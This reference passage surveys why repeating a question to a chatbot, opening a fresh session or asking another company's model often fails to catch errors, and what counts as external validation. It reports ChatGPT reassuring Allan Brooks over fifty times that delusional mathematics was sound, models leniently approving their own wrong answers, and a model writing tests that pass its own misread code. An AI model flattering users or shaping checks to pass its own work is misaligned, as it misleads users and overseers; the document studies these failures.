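In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted an error as systematic if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's most likely answer. They then used four open models and two sets of questions to test how well several methods separated right answers from systematic errors and from other errors.

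| Method | Ranking score, unstable errors | Ranking score, systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on similar questions | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy does badly on systematic errors almost by definition, since Tan and colleagues identified those errors by their lack of variation. It can even do worse than chance, because some right answers vary a little and so look less certain than the systematic errors. The results for P(True) and the probe are more informative, because neither method counts how often answers agree, yet both also did worse on systematic errors. The probe still kept a fair amount of its accuracy, so these errors can sometimes be distinguished from knowledge inside the model.

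Tan and colleagues also compared nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models. Larger models made far fewer unstable errors but about as many systematic errors, or slightly more. If this continues, resampling will catch a shrinking share of mistakes as models improve.

Results from more recent models are similar. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions, mostly from professional exams, and on altered versions that reordered the options, translated the question or added irrelevant text. An error that persists across these changes would presumably also persist if the same question were simply repeated.

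| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent across versions | 19,579 | 1,213 |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 |

Keeping only the consistent answers cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but the answers kept still contained 60% of the errors. In 78% of those errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. Requiring perfect consistency made almost no difference.

Inconsistency was much stronger evidence that an answer was wrong than consistency was that it was right. A wrong answer was about 5.3 times as likely as a right one to be inconsistent, and finding inconsistency lowered the probability that an answer was right from 0.91 to 0.66. A right answer was only about 1.5 times as likely as a wrong one to be consistent, so finding consistency raised the probability only to 0.94.

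Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that agreement could be even weaker evidence of a correct answer on harder questions. Students on a graduate course collected 265,000 answers from three GPT-4.1 models, asking each question 50 times. On GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions, GPT-4.1 itself gave the same answer at least 80% of the time for 77% of the entries, and it was wrong on 48% of those. Ding then ran a smaller check on Claude models, sampling ten answers to each of 48 questions. The likelihood ratios below are calculated from the published accuracies.

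| Model | Right overall | Right when at least 80% of samples agree | Likelihood ratio of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 52% | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58% | 64% | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 80% | 2.3 |

Opus 4.7 gave the same answer repeatedly more often than Sonnet 4.6, but its agreement was weaker evidence that the answer was correct. Ding saw the same pattern in the GPT-4.1 family, where the largest model was the most consistent but no more accurate than the middle one. The Claude figures are rough because they come from only 48 questions. A few of the GPQA questions may also have wrong answers in the key, which would cause some consistent, correct answers to be marked as errors.

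### Does a repeated failure mean a false belief?

*MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on mortgage applications, infers that most errors of current models are systematic. The evidence comes from pairs of documents that pose the same problem. An error on one version made an error on the other 6.8 times as likely for GPT-5.5, and between 3.0 and 10.7 times as likely for the other models. The paper attributes the overwhelming majority of errors to false beliefs.

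Those ratios are weaker evidence than they look, because pure guessing can produce them. A model might always get the easy half of a test right and pick at random among four options on the hard half. If its first answer to a question is wrong, the question must be hard, so its second answer has a 75% chance of being wrong. If its first answer is right, the question is probably easy, and that chance is 15%. The ratio is 5, even though the model has no false beliefs. Resampling would easily expose its errors, because its guesses would differ.

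A better test is whether the model fails in the same way each time. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) asked models to follow tangled paths in an image and list eight colours in order, a task with many possible wrong answers. When two runs of a model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence in 47% of cases for GPT-5.4, 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 74% for GLM-4.6V. Chance is very unlikely to produce this much agreement. In the remaining cases, about half for GPT-5.4, the two wrong answers differed, so a second run would have revealed the failure.

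### How many independent answers is a sample worth?

Statisticians have a formula for the value of observations that tend to be wrong together. They developed it for surveys, where five people from one household tell a pollster less than five strangers do. For n answers whose errors have correlation ρ, the *effective sample size* is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ, the correlation between errors in the answers, is 0, a mistake in one answer gives no information about the others, and n answers count as n independent answers. If ρ is 1, the answers are always right or wrong together, and any number of them counts as one. With ρ = 0.5, eight answers count as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.5), or about 1.8 independent answers.

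The formula for n_eff is based on how precisely a sample of answers measures a model's accuracy. If the model is right with probability s, the share of right answers among n independent ones has a variance of s(1 − s)/n. A correlation of ρ between each pair of answers multiplies this variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, so the sample is only as precise as n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent answers. As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.5, even a thousand answers measure accuracy less precisely than two independent ones would.

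The same arithmetic applies to any set of correlated mistakes. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) applied it to software that grades maths answers. The grading errors on eight answers to one problem had a correlation of 0.53, so the eight grades were equivalent to about 1.7 independent grades.

In *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured correlations of roughly 0.45 to 0.6 between repeated answers from the same model, using three small open models on GSM8K. At those correlations, 32 samples are equivalent to between 1.7 and 2.1 independent ones. One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, was right in 79% of single attempts. If its errors had been independent, a majority vote over 32 attempts would have been right practically every time, but it was right 82% of the time.

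Bay and Yearick ran five separate sessions on the same problems and found that the model's chance of success on each problem hardly changed between sessions. The remaining correlation within a problem was about 0.0007. Repeated answers to one question therefore behave like independent flips of a single biased coin. The large ρ comes from differences between questions, because the coin is biased towards the right answer on some and towards a wrong one on others.

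Suppose two models are each right 75% of the time. The first has a 75% chance of being right on every question, so its ρ is 0 and a majority of nine answers would be right about 95% of the time. The second answers three-quarters of questions correctly every time and the rest incorrectly every time, so its ρ is 1 and nine answers are no better than one. A user who repeats one question to the second model learns which answer it gives but not whether that answer is right, because the answers agree perfectly either way.

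Real models fall between the two. The formula is exact for estimating a model's average accuracy, but it is only a rough guide to how far agreement should raise confidence in a single answer. Where someone has collected the data, likelihood ratios like those from the finance and science questions measure that increase directly.

### What resampling can reveal

Resampling is good at exposing errors that depend on chance, such as slips in a long calculation or details that a model makes up because its weights hold little about the subject. *Varghese* was partly an error of this kind. Willison's varied results suggest that asking again in a few fresh sessions might have warned Schwartz when questions in the original conversation did not. Differing replies would not have shown him which was right, but they would have given him a reason to search.

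Comparing repeated answers won't expose a misconception that the model learned from many texts, a fact that has changed since training, or a reasoning mistake that the model makes every time. The invented operations research textbook would have passed this check, because GPT-4 named the same authors every time. Repetition also doesn't help when the question itself contains the mistake. A user who asks twenty times why a treaty failed, when it didn't, may well get twenty similar explanations. Answers can also agree because the model's searches all led to the same wrong page.

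Some errors look systematic only because the question is presented the same way each time. Ding reordered the options in 48 of the GPQA questions, and GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer through all three orders on 56% of them. Part of its agreement with itself had depended on the order of the options. Fifty more samples in the original order would have repeated an error that one sample in a new order might have revealed.

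Changing the prompt doesn't make a model's answers independent. Yu and colleagues gave models eight different prompts for each problem, such as asking them to solve it with algebra or by estimation. The correlation between errors fell by 16% on average, which made eight answers equivalent to about 0.3 more independent answers than before. Different prompts can lead a model to use different parts of what it learned, but they can't supply facts it never learned or correct those it learned wrongly.

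## A new conversation or a different model

A user who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask the same chatbot again in a new conversation, or ask another company's chatbot. Either step makes the second answer more independent of the first, but not fully independent, because each removes only some of the causes that the two answers can share.

| Source of the second answer | Transcript | Weights | Training data |
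|---|---|---|---|
| The same conversation | Same | Same | Same |
| A fresh session with the same model | Absent, unless the product's memory carries some of it over | Same | Same |
| A different model that receives the old transcript | Same | Different | Overlapping |
| A different model in a fresh session | Absent | Different | Overlapping |

Companies train their models on much of the same public text. If many websites give the wrong year for a treaty, two companies' models may both have learned that year. The user can also lead both models to the same error, because someone who takes a claim from one chatbot to another usually repeats its wording, and perhaps the first chatbot's arguments.

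### Allan Brooks's second chatbot

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. After 300 hours of conversation over three weeks, he believed he had discovered mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the world's payments. The New York Times analysed the transcript that August in an article that DT Next also published, as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*.

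Brooks had doubts throughout and asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him every time. When he asked early on whether he sounded delusional, it replied that he was "not even remotely crazy". When he asked near the end whether the whole thing had been a hallucination, it answered, "The work is sound." If ChatGPT would have said this whatever the quality of the mathematics, it was what Goldman calls a non-discriminating reflector, and 50 reassurances gave Brooks no more evidence than one.

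Brooks then turned to Google's Gemini, which he used at work, and described what he and ChatGPT had built and what it could do. Gemini put the chance that this was true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He confronted ChatGPT again, and after a long exchange it admitted that the discovery was not real. Fortune (2025) also reports the Gemini exchange but attributes it to the Times, so the article is not independent confirmation.

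Gemini had different weights and had not received the transcript, and either difference could explain its reply. The Times tested whether changing the model alone would help. It gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts from the conversation, each under 20 messages long, and asked for the next reply. Both models answered much as ChatGPT had, no matter which part of the conversation the excerpt came from. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and had not eaten that day, they confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat.

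The Times concluded that Gemini broke the delusion because it received the whole fantastic story in the first message instead of piece by piece. That is plausible, but the article reports no test in which ChatGPT received Brooks's summary in a fresh session, so it is unclear whether he needed a different model. Gemini is also not obviously the better judge. In a later study that 404 Media reported, Gemini and Grok performed worst with users who showed signs of delusion, though the versions may have differed from the one Brooks used.

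A new ChatGPT conversation might not have been an independent test for Brooks. Three months earlier, OpenAI had released a feature, on by default, that lets ChatGPT recall earlier chats. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript for the Times, said that with this feature, "when you start a fresh chat, it's actually not fresh". Users can turn the feature off.

Gemini's answer was independent of ChatGPT's weights and of three weeks of flattery, but it still depended on Brooks's description, which repeated what ChatGPT had told him. The article does not mention his showing Gemini any formulas or code, so Gemini was judging his story rather than checking the mathematics. Almost any amateur who reports a world-changing discovery made with a chatbot is mistaken, so a figure near zero was sensible, but Gemini might have given the same figure to the rare person who was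 right. Its reply told Brooks how rarely such stories are true, which he badly needed to hear. The mathematician Terence Tao came closer to checking the mathematics when he looked at the formulas and programs for the Times and was not persuaded by them.

### Reviewing work in a fresh session

Brooks's case is a single, extreme conversation. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), Song Tae-Eun (not the Song who ran the grammar experiments) tested fresh sessions on more ordinary work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Five errors, such as a wrong fact or an internal contradiction, were then planted in each piece, for a total of 150. The same model reviewed every piece both in the conversation that had produced it and in a fresh session that contained only the piece. Other reviews repeated the check in the original conversation, or used a fresh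 session that also contained the original request.

Song scored the reviews with F1, which Cohen and colleagues also used. Here it combines precision (the share of listed problems that were planted errors) with recall (the share of planted errors found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a review lists six problems and two of them are among the five planted errors, its precision is 33%, its recall is 40% and its F1 is 36%. F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high, so a reviewer can't get a good score by flagging everything.

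The first version of the paper, from March 2026, reported that fresh-session review was significantly better than same-session review, with an F1 of 28.6% against about 24.5%. While preparing a later paper, Song rechecked the records and found two problems. The significance test had used only the first of three runs. In the third run of same-session reviews, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the results files, so Song could not confirm that they were the model's unedited output and excluded that run.

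| Review by Claude | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, piece only | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% |
| Fresh session with the original request | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% |
| Same session | 25.7% | 28.6% | 19.4% (excluded) |
| Same session, second review | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% |

The excluded run was the worst of the same-session runs, so dropping it raised the same-session average to 27.1%. The remaining gap of 1.5 points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). The difference stays just significant (p = 0.043) only if the run is included, and Song does not trust that run's file. He describes the other Claude records as unverified rather than clean, because they don't include raw model output either.

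The experiment may also have understated how well fresh sessions did. In the first run, 20 of the 30 fresh-session reviews were in English, but the software matched reviews to the planted errors by comparing Korean keywords. The data therefore don't show whether a fresh session helps, only that one review in a fresh session was better than a second review in the old conversation (28.6% against 21.7%).

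*More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) tested whether a second round would improve on a single fresh review. A reviewer asked questions about each piece, a separate session answered them, and a new reviewer read the exchange and checked the piece again. The average number of planted errors found rose from 2.6 to 3.0 out of five, but false alarms rose by 62%, from 5.2 to 8.5. The second round added about nine false alarms for each additional error found. Song suggests that a reviewer that has to find new errors will invent some once the easy ones have been found.

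Part of that increase was inevitable, since the totals include the findings of both rounds. Some of the false alarms may also have been real defects that nobody had planted. In October Song wrote that he does not rely on the conclusions of his three earlier reports, including this one. The danger he describes still applies to someone checking a single claim, because if a user keeps opening new sessions and asking what is wrong with a true statement, the model will probably name some supposed error.

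### When a model judges its own mistakes

Starting a new conversation doesn't change the model's weights. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for six small open models that answer questions about medical images. Each model answered questions from five collections. It then received the image, the question and its own answer in a fresh context and judged whether the answer was correct.

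The paper's averages imply that the models approved about 84% of right answers and 73% of wrong ones. An approval was therefore only about 1.15 times as likely for a right answer as for a wrong one, even though the models no longer had the transcript.

Jin and colleagues tested whether the models were lenient towards all wrong answers or especially towards their own. They had all six models judge every wrong answer that any of them had produced, without saying which model had written it, for a total of 122,364 judgements. They then used a statistical model to adjust for how readily each judge approved answers and how believable each model's errors were. All six judges were still more likely to approve their own wrong answers than other models', with *odds ratios* from 2.32 to 8.53.

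An odds ratio multiplies odds, not percentages. Suppose a judge approves half of the wrong answers that other models write, or odds of 1 to 1. With an odds ratio of 2.32, the odds that it approves a comparable wrong answer of its own are 2.32 to 1, a probability of about 70%. With a ratio of 8.53, the probability is about 90%.

The models might have preferred answers in their own style. Jin and colleagues tested this with equal numbers of right and wrong answers and found that the preference for a model's own answers was about 7 percentage points stronger when the answers were wrong. Style may explain some of the leniency, but probably not all of it. The rest could come from blind spots, where whatever made a model misread the image the first time makes it do so again.

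Hiding the first answer didn't solve the problem. When the models answered the question again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, 79% of the new answers repeated the error or were compatible with it, and only about 8% were right. Tran's fresh sessions corrected none of the 81 persistent errors.

A more specific question helped. Suppose one answer places a shadow in the left lung and another places it in the right. Jin and colleagues propose having the model report only which side the shadow is on, without seeing either answer, and then decide in a separate step which answer that observation supports. This cut approval of wrong answers to about 40%. Approval of right answers also fell, to about 62%, so the likelihood ratio of an approval rose only to about 1.6. This improvement came without changing the model's weights. *VeriHarness* (2026) likewise argues that a model can usefully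 check its own work if the check has a narrower task, different information or a source to look up.

The models tested had 4 to 8 billion weights and worked on images, and larger models may be less likely to accept their own mistakes about text. Still, based on these results, asking "Is this right?" in a new conversation is a much weaker check than the word "fresh" suggests.

### A reviewer from another company

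Using a different model removes the shared weights. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, gave the same 30 pieces to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models, all in fresh sessions. On its own, GPT-5.4 had an F1 of about 32%, not significantly better than Claude's 28.6%. The cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 24% and 27%, so switching to a weaker model did not improve the result.

Combining a Claude review with a GPT-5.4 review caught more errors than either review alone. In the first run, one Claude review found 56 of the 150 planted errors and one GPT-5.4 review found 64. They had 35 in common, so together they found 85, or 56.7%. Two Claude reviews together found only 64, or 42.7%. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%.

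The second company's model may have helped because it notices different things, or just because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. To check, Song compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews. On the 29 pieces where every session had worked, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference small enough to be chance. The experiment therefore can't separate the two effects.

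The overlap between reviews gives some evidence that the models did differ. Two fresh Claude sessions both found, on average, 52% of the errors that at least one of them found. The overlap was 60% between a fresh Claude review and one from the original conversation, so removing the transcript made no visible difference to which errors Claude noticed. Claude's overlap with other models was lower, at 46% with GPT-5.4 and 37% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. These comparisons are rough because overlap also depends on how many errors each reviewer finds.

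The reviews by Claude and GPT-5.4 were still not independent. Together they found 85 errors, but they would have found about 96 if whether one review caught an error had been unrelated to whether the other did. Some errors were probably hard for both models to find.

A different model also makes its own mistakes. Song attributed 187 of the 1,995 false alarms from the other companies' models to the reviewer's training. In 136 of these, the reviewer objected that a tool or feature mentioned in Claude's text did not exist. A user who asks a second chatbot about something recent or obscure may likewise be told that it does not exist, when it is merely missing from the model's training data.

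Evidence from a wider range of models favours switching to a different model. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), Lu, Teehan and colleagues had 37 open models solve problems and then judge solutions. They measured the gain from a judge as the share of approved solutions that were right, minus the share of all solutions that were right. The gain was smallest when models judged their own solutions and largest when they judged solutions from other model families. It also shrank as the judge's own solutions became more like those of the model being judged. Better problem-solvers were more likely to approve wrong solutions from their own family. Lu and colleagues suggest that the newest models gained little from an extra self-check because they had already checked their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions.

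*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) reports no benefit from switching to a different model to check evidence. In the study, models proposed quotations for and against a claim, another model audited each quotation, and a program worked out the verdict. Verdicts were right 77% to 81% of the time whichever model did the auditing. An auditor from another model family did not make the verdicts more reliable or more independent of a single model's reading of the same evidence. Asking one model five times, with the passages in a different order each time, raised its score from 186 to 196 claims out of 300, about as much as using all the separate roles did.

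The results may differ because the studies used different tasks. Lu and colleagues found the largest gains in mathematics and logic, where a judge can work through the problem in its own way. In the fact-checking study, every model read the same few passages and could not look anything up, so a misleading passage could mislead them all.

### Different models, same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models make the same mistake. They took multiple-choice questions that both models had got wrong and counted how often both had chosen the same wrong option. Across 71 models the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked among the three wrong options at random. Across another 349 models, on questions with up to ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

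Random picking is a low baseline for agreement, since some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract people too. But a mistake that two models share because it is tempting misleads a user as much as one they both learned from the same page. Switching companies also helped surprisingly little. Other things being equal, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 points more often in the smaller group of models and 7 points more often in the larger. More accurate models had more of their errors in common, even across companies. Products with different names may also be more closely related than a user can tell. One Google model and one model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

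Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two replies was better, on 400 pairs with a known correct choice. The models were right about 92% of the time, but their errors were correlated at 0.56. By the effective sample size formula, the three judges were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Across all six leading models in the study, errors were about as strongly correlated between models from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40).

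The correlation makes it possible to estimate what a second opinion is worth. If two models each err with probability q and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both are wrong is

P(both wrong) = q² + ρq(1 − q)

If each model has an error rate of q = 0.08 and their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.56, the probability that both are wrong is about 0.048, compared with 0.006 for independent models. So when the first model is wrong, the second is wrong too about 60% of the time (0.048/0.08), and because there are only two options, they give the same wrong answer. When the first is right, the second agrees about 96.5% of the time. Agreement is therefore about 1.6 times as likely when the first model is right as when it is wrong (a likelihood ratio of 0.965/0.595).

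| Second model's verdict | Probability that the first was right, if errors are independent | With a correlation of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Not asked | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Agrees | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Disagrees | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Agreement removes only about three-eighths of the user's remaining doubt, whereas independent agreement would remove nine-tenths. Disagreement is much more informative. It lowers the probability that the first answer was right from 0.92 to 0.50, because the two models are equally reliable and one of them must be wrong. But correlated errors also make disagreement rarer, and the second model agrees with most of the first model's mistakes.

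Choosing a very different model doesn't automatically solve this. The small open models in the study had errors nearly independent of the leading models' errors, with a correlation of 0.07. But they were right only about 66% of the time, so agreement from one of them would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. That is slightly less than for agreement from another leading model, even though a leading model is more likely to repeat the first one's mistakes.

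Some pairs of models are more independent than others, and company names are a poor guide to which. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models by compressing their replies to open-ended questions. Replies with similar patterns take less space when compressed together than unrelated texts do. On separate tests, after correcting for chance, the pairs whose writing differed most shared about half as many wrong answers as the pairs whose writing was most alike. An ordinary user doesn't have these measurements and can't easily tell how independent a second chatbot is of the first.

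AI models often fail on the same cases in specialised fields. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven medical AI systems on difficult cases from real patients. On 9 of 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option, and all seven missed a second fracture on one hip X-ray. The paper concludes that "asking a second vendor is not really a second opinion". That conclusion is fair for these patients, but the benchmark collects cases on which leading models fail, so it is weak evidence of how often they fail together on routine ones.

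Asking more models does not necessarily help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) also found that the best of seven models was right more often (95.3%) than the group's most common answer (88.6%).

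Yet at least one of the 15 models had the right answer on 98.4% of the Colombian questions. A lawyer who consulted all of them would nearly always have seen the right answer, but when most of the models were wrong, following the majority would have led the lawyer to reject it.

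## What counts as external validation

Many checks on a chatbot's answer are only partly independent of the chatbot, which may have run the search, written the test or advised the expert. The definition below is a way to find the weak point in such a check. It is this reference's own synthesis, not an established standard. A check counts as external validation of a claim if it meets four conditions:

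1. *Outside source*: something other than the model's answers fixes the result.
2. *Sensitivity*: the result would probably differ if the claim were false.
3. *Direct view*: the user sees the result itself, not the model's account of it.
4. *Right claim*: the check tests the claim that the user needs, not a similar or weaker one.

The Eleventh Circuit clerk's search for *Varghese* meets all four conditions. The result depended on the court's filing records, a real case would have turned up in them, and the judge needed to know whether the case existed. He relied on the clerk's report of the result, but the direct-view condition is meant to exclude the model's account, not a court official's. A coin toss is an outside source that the user can view directly, but it fails the sensitivity condition because its result doesn't depend on whether the model's claim is true.

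A check is sensitive if its likelihood ratio is well away from 1. How far away it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be, so a check that is good enough for a restaurant's opening hours may not be good enough for a court filing.

A check can be useful without counting as external validation. Passing cross-examination was evidence that GPT-3's trivia answers were right, but GPT-3 produced all the answers and verdicts, so nothing outside the model had confirmed any of them.

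### Six borderline cases

| Check | Outside source | Sensitivity | Direct view | Right claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search that the model runs in the same chat | Partly met | Depends on the query | Met if the user opens the page | Met if the passage covers the claim |
| Source that exists but does not support the claim | Met | Failed | Met | Failed |
| Code that runs without an error | Met | Weak | Met if the user runs it | Failed if the user needs correct output |
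| Tests written by the model that wrote the code | Partly met | Failed for mistakes that code and tests share | Met if the user runs them | Depends on the tests |
| Tool result that the model only reports | Unknown | Unknown | Failed | Unknown |
| Human expert who consulted the same chatbot | Met if the expert also used something else | Depends on what else the expert used | Met | Usually met |

Other people wrote the pages that a web search returns, so the contents don't depend on the model's answer. But the model writes the query and picks the page. If it has said that a treaty collapsed in 1931 and then searches for the reasons, the search engine will favour pages that mention a collapse, and a page about the treaty's survival may not appear. The user can correct most of this bias by opening the page, reading the passage, and running another search that asks the question without including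 the answer. These steps don't help if the page's author got the date from a chatbot.

Confirming that a cited source exists does not test the claim, because the source would exist whether or not the claim was true. Models in the HalluHard tests often cited real sources that did not support their claims, so the user also has to read the source.

Running code is often far better than asking the model for a number again. *FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype that answers questions about companies' finances. Mistral-7B, a small open model, got 29% of 100 financial calculations right on its own, whereas Python got all of them right. But a program that runs without an error may still do the wrong thing, such as deduct tax twice from every paycheck. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that bugs in which software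 breaks the unstated rules for how it should behave rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

Tests should catch such bugs, but whether they do depends largely on who wrote them. A shop owner might ask a model for a program that adds a late fee to bills more than 30 days overdue. The model writes one that adds the fee from day 30 onwards, then writes a test that expects a fee on day 30, and the test passes. Running the test only checked the code against the model's own misreading of the request. Programmers sometimes break code on purpose to see whether a test fails. This exposes tests that would pass whatever the code did, but it wouldn't expose the misreading here. The owner would do better to work out the fees on a few bills by hand and use those as the tests.

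A model's report of a tool result may be accurate, but a user who sees only the reply can't tell whether the figure came from the tool. When Rajpurohit and colleagues gave Mistral-7B live share prices for ten companies, it copied all ten exactly. Without the prices, it still gave ten figures, which were off by 210% on average. To check a figure, the user would need to see the tool's output or look up the price themselves.

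An expert who asks the same chatbot and passes on its reply is like one of Goldman's disciples, and adds nothing. A pharmacist who reads the chatbot's answer about a dose and then looks the dose up in a reference book provides a proper outside check. Many experts will do something in between, reading the chatbot's answer and finding it plausible. How much their agreement adds depends on how many of the chatbot's mistakes they would have noticed. Asking them what they looked at is more useful than asking whether they are sure, and a person can usually remember what they looked at.

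### When the answer and the check use the same document

Rajpurohit and colleagues also measured what happens when a check lacks an outside source. They took 60 questions about companies' official filings, each with a passage containing the right figure, and made a copy of each passage with that figure wrong by a plausible amount, such as 18% too high or 27% too low. Mistral-7B answered every question five times from each version.

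| | Original passage | Altered passage |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement among the five answers | 55% | 59% |
| Majority answer was right | 50% | 0% |

The answers agreed slightly more often when they were all wrong, because the model had read the same wrong number each time. Checking the answers for consistency would not have revealed the error.

Two automatic checks then tested the answers that came from altered passages. One looked for each answer's figure in the altered passage and flagged 35% of the answers. The other looked in the original passage and flagged 77%, including every answer that the first check had flagged.

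As with Wittgenstein's newspapers, checking against the altered passage can catch a figure that the model miscopied, but not one that was wrong before the model read it. If the model had given the true figure, the check would normally have flagged it as an error, since the altered passage no longer contained it.

Even the better check missed 23% of the wrong answers. It failed the right-claim condition because it tested only whether a figure appeared in the original passage, and a passage full of figures contains many that answer other questions. On unaltered passages, half the answers were wrong and neither check reduced the share of undetected errors, though the researchers attributed those errors to the difficulty of extracting figures from raw tables.

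The 77% is an upper bound, because the researchers already had the correct passage, whereas a user would have to find it. The test was also small and used a weak model. DeepSeek-R1-8B, a model trained to reason before answering, did no better at recovering the truth. On 40 of the questions, its accuracy fell from 35% to 3%, and the two checks flagged 68% and 90% of its answers.

A similar problem appeared when the researchers tried the whole prototype. They asked how NVIDIA's revenue and margins had changed in the last quarter, and it presented sample figures for AMD, a rival chipmaker, as NVIDIA's and left out margins entirely. Python had done the arithmetic correctly, and the automatic validator passed the answer because every number matched the system's notes and every cited passage existed. The validator did not check which company the notes described. A user could have found the mistake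 by opening NVIDIA's filing.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Machine-checked proof is the clearest example of a check that works no matter how unreliable the model is. A *proof assistant*, such as Lean or Rocq, is software for writing mathematics in a language precise enough for a computer to follow. A person or a model writes a formal statement and its proof. A small program, the *kernel*, checks that every step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't.

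In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) argues that proof writing is one of the best uses for language models for this reason. If a model invents a step, the checker rejects the proof regardless of the model's confidence or explanations, and the model has to try again. The direct-view condition is easy to meet because anyone with the files can run the kernel on their own computer. The right-claim condition is harder to meet because the kernel checks the proof of a statement but can't check whether that statement is the one the user meant.

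Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports work with the company Theorem on 123 open-source software libraries. Programmers had already written *fuzz tests* for these libraries. Such tests feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes, but they can't rule out a crash because they try only some of the possible inputs. Claude wrote proofs covering all possible inputs up to a limit.

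EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for 239 of the test programs, the proofs show that the program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (an assertion is a condition that the programmer wrote into the code and expected always to hold). The people who wrote the fuzz tests had already decided what counted as a failure, so Claude didn't choose its own standard. Rocq's kernel checked the proofs.

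Nobody could have read all the proofs. The Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts their length at about 180 million lines, while software researcher Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) puts it at a billion. The difference hardly matters, because a kernel can check the proofs.

The proofs cover only single-threaded programs in a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory. They don't cover programs that load other code as they run, or faulty hardware. Most laptops don't have RISC-V processors, so they run a different compiled version of the library. Where Claude had to patch a bug first, the proof applies to the patched code, not to copies people installed earlier.

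A proof that a program never crashes also doesn't show that its output is correct. A library that decoded every photograph upside down could satisfy such a proof. Keles therefore recommends saying which properties of a program someone has verified, and never just that they have verified the program.

Whether the direct-view condition is met depends on the reader. Anthropic is publishing proofs for the programs that needed no changes and has invited others to verify them. Readers can run Rocq on those files and see the result themselves, but if they only read the announcement, they are relying on Anthropic.

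### Whether the formal statement means what the user meant

Under one form of the extreme value theorem, a continuous function on a nonempty compact set reaches its maximum somewhere in the set. (A compact set of real numbers is bounded and includes its endpoints.) *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three versions of the theorem in Lean, all of which Lean accepts as well-formed statements. One is correct. Another omits the requirement that the set be nonempty, which makes it false, because a function on an empty set has no maximum. The third reverses the order of "for every" and "there exists", so it requires only that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as high. This is trivially true because the two points can be the same.

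The kernel would reject any attempted proof of the false version, since no valid proof exists, but it would accept a proof of the trivial version. The dangerous mistakes are therefore those that make a statement weaker or more trivial than intended.

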